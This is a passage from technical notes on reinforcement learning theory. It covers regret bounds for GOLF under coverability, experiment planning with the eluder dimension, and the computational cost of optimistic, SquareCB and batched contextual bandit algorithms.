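The inner sum over $z$ in the second factor is the squared Bellman error under past policies, which GOLF's confidence set keeps at order β, so this factor is of order $\sqrt{\beta T}$. In the first factor, $d_t(z)$ is at most $C\mu(z)$, and the ratios $d_t(z)/D_t(z)$ add up to at most $2\log T$ for each pair once it is no longer fresh. The regret over all $H$ steps is therefore of order

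$$H\sqrt{C\,\beta\,T\log T} .$$

The proof uses completeness, as before, but no eluder dimension.

In the earlier example where each state is a picture from one of two hidden situations, $C$ is at most $2A$ however many pictures there are. So plain GOLF has a $\sqrt T$ regret bound, whereas the argument through the V-type Bellman rank required extra random actions.

A contextual bandit with random contexts has $C\le A$, since μ can combine the distribution of contexts with a uniform choice of action. The optimistic learner that lost 500,000 on a million contexts did so because it chose a new function after seeing each context. To apply GOLF, we can treat the context as the state at a second step, after a fixed starting state. GOLF then chooses one candidate by its average value before it sees the context. If it picks $f_i$, it plays the second action only in context $i$, which comes up on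 average once in a million rounds, so its expected loss over a million rounds is about 0.5.

Coverability helps only if the learner has a suitable class of value functions. Li proves that a learner with only a class of policies, and no guarantee that any of them is optimal, can need a number of samples exponential in the horizon even when $C$ is a constant.

### Planning an experiment in advance

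Some organisations cannot adapt their data collection to results, for example because the effect of a health reminder takes weeks to appear. In *Experiment Planning with Function Approximation*, Pacchiano, Lee and Brunskill (2024) study a learner that starts with many sample contexts but no rewards. It must fix all $T$ data-collection policies in advance, then use the rewards it observes to find a policy within ε of the best.

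The eluder dimension is useful here because the width of a set of functions depends on which points the learner has visited, not on the rewards there. The planner goes through the sample contexts, picks the action with the largest width in each, and adds that point to its imaginary data. The widths shrink as they would in a real run. After deployment, the learner computes the policies that an optimistic algorithm would have followed on the collected data and picks one at random. About $d\log|\mathcal F|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough, where $d$ is the eluder dimension. This matches what the regret bound for optimism implies for an adaptive learner.

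Choosing actions uniformly at random needs about $A\log|\mathcal F|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which matches SquareCB. For two actions, a million contexts and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,800 rounds up to constants, while the bound for the eluder planner is 1.4 billion. Uniform sampling also works if the learner knows only that the true function is in one of $M$ classes, with $\log|\mathcal F|$ replaced by the larger of $\log M$ and $\log|\mathcal F|$.

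Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for some structured classes an adaptive learner needs far fewer samples than any plan fixed in advance, and fewer than the bounds for optimism or SquareCB suggest. This can happen when one action reveals which of 1,000 others is informative. An adaptive learner then needs two plays to get the information, while a fixed plan has to include nearly all of the 1,000.

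### What the learner has to compute

Most of these algorithms assume an oracle, a subroutine that returns the least-squares fit in the function class. This fit is routine to compute for linear functions, but neural networks are fitted by gradient descent instead, which is not guaranteed to find the best fit.

Optimism needs more than the fit, because it has to find the largest value that any function in the confidence set gives to an action. One way is to add an imaginary observation at $a$ with a reward $R$ at least as large as any possible value, and minimise

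$$L_t(f) + w\left(f(a)-R\right)^2 .$$

The minimiser has the largest value at $a$ among all functions whose loss is no greater than its own. Raising the weight $w$ until the loss reaches the maximum allowed in a loss-level set therefore gives the upper bound, at least for convex classes, where the loss changes continuously with $w$. With two actions and 20 values of $w$ per action, a million rounds require 40 million regressions. When the action space is continuous, the learner also has to maximise the upper bound over actions, which is NP-hard even for some linear problems.

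In each round, SquareCB updates its forecaster once and does a calculation for each action. The algorithm based on the decision-estimation coefficient must solve a min–max problem over the whole class in every round, unless a formula like inverse-gap weighting is available.

Recent policy optimisation methods need even less computation. A 2026 method by Levy and Mansour adds an exploration bonus, but to evaluate it in a new context the learner has to reconstruct its past action probabilities from all its earlier fits. The batched algorithm of Attias and colleagues uses no bonus and refits only at the start of each epoch. Epochs double in length, so a million rounds take about 20 regressions. In an epoch of length $B$, the learner draws a whole number $K$ between 0 and $B-1$ at random and plays action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta K\hat f(x,a)}$. The learner explores almost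 uniformly when $K$ is small and mostly follows the fit when $K$ is large. The regret bound is the same up to logarithmic factors.

These savings apply to contextual bandits with few actions. In Markov decision processes, GOLF and value-targeted regression still have to search the confidence set for the most favourable candidate. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that avoids this search, but only when the function class is linear and Bellman complete and the transitions are deterministic.
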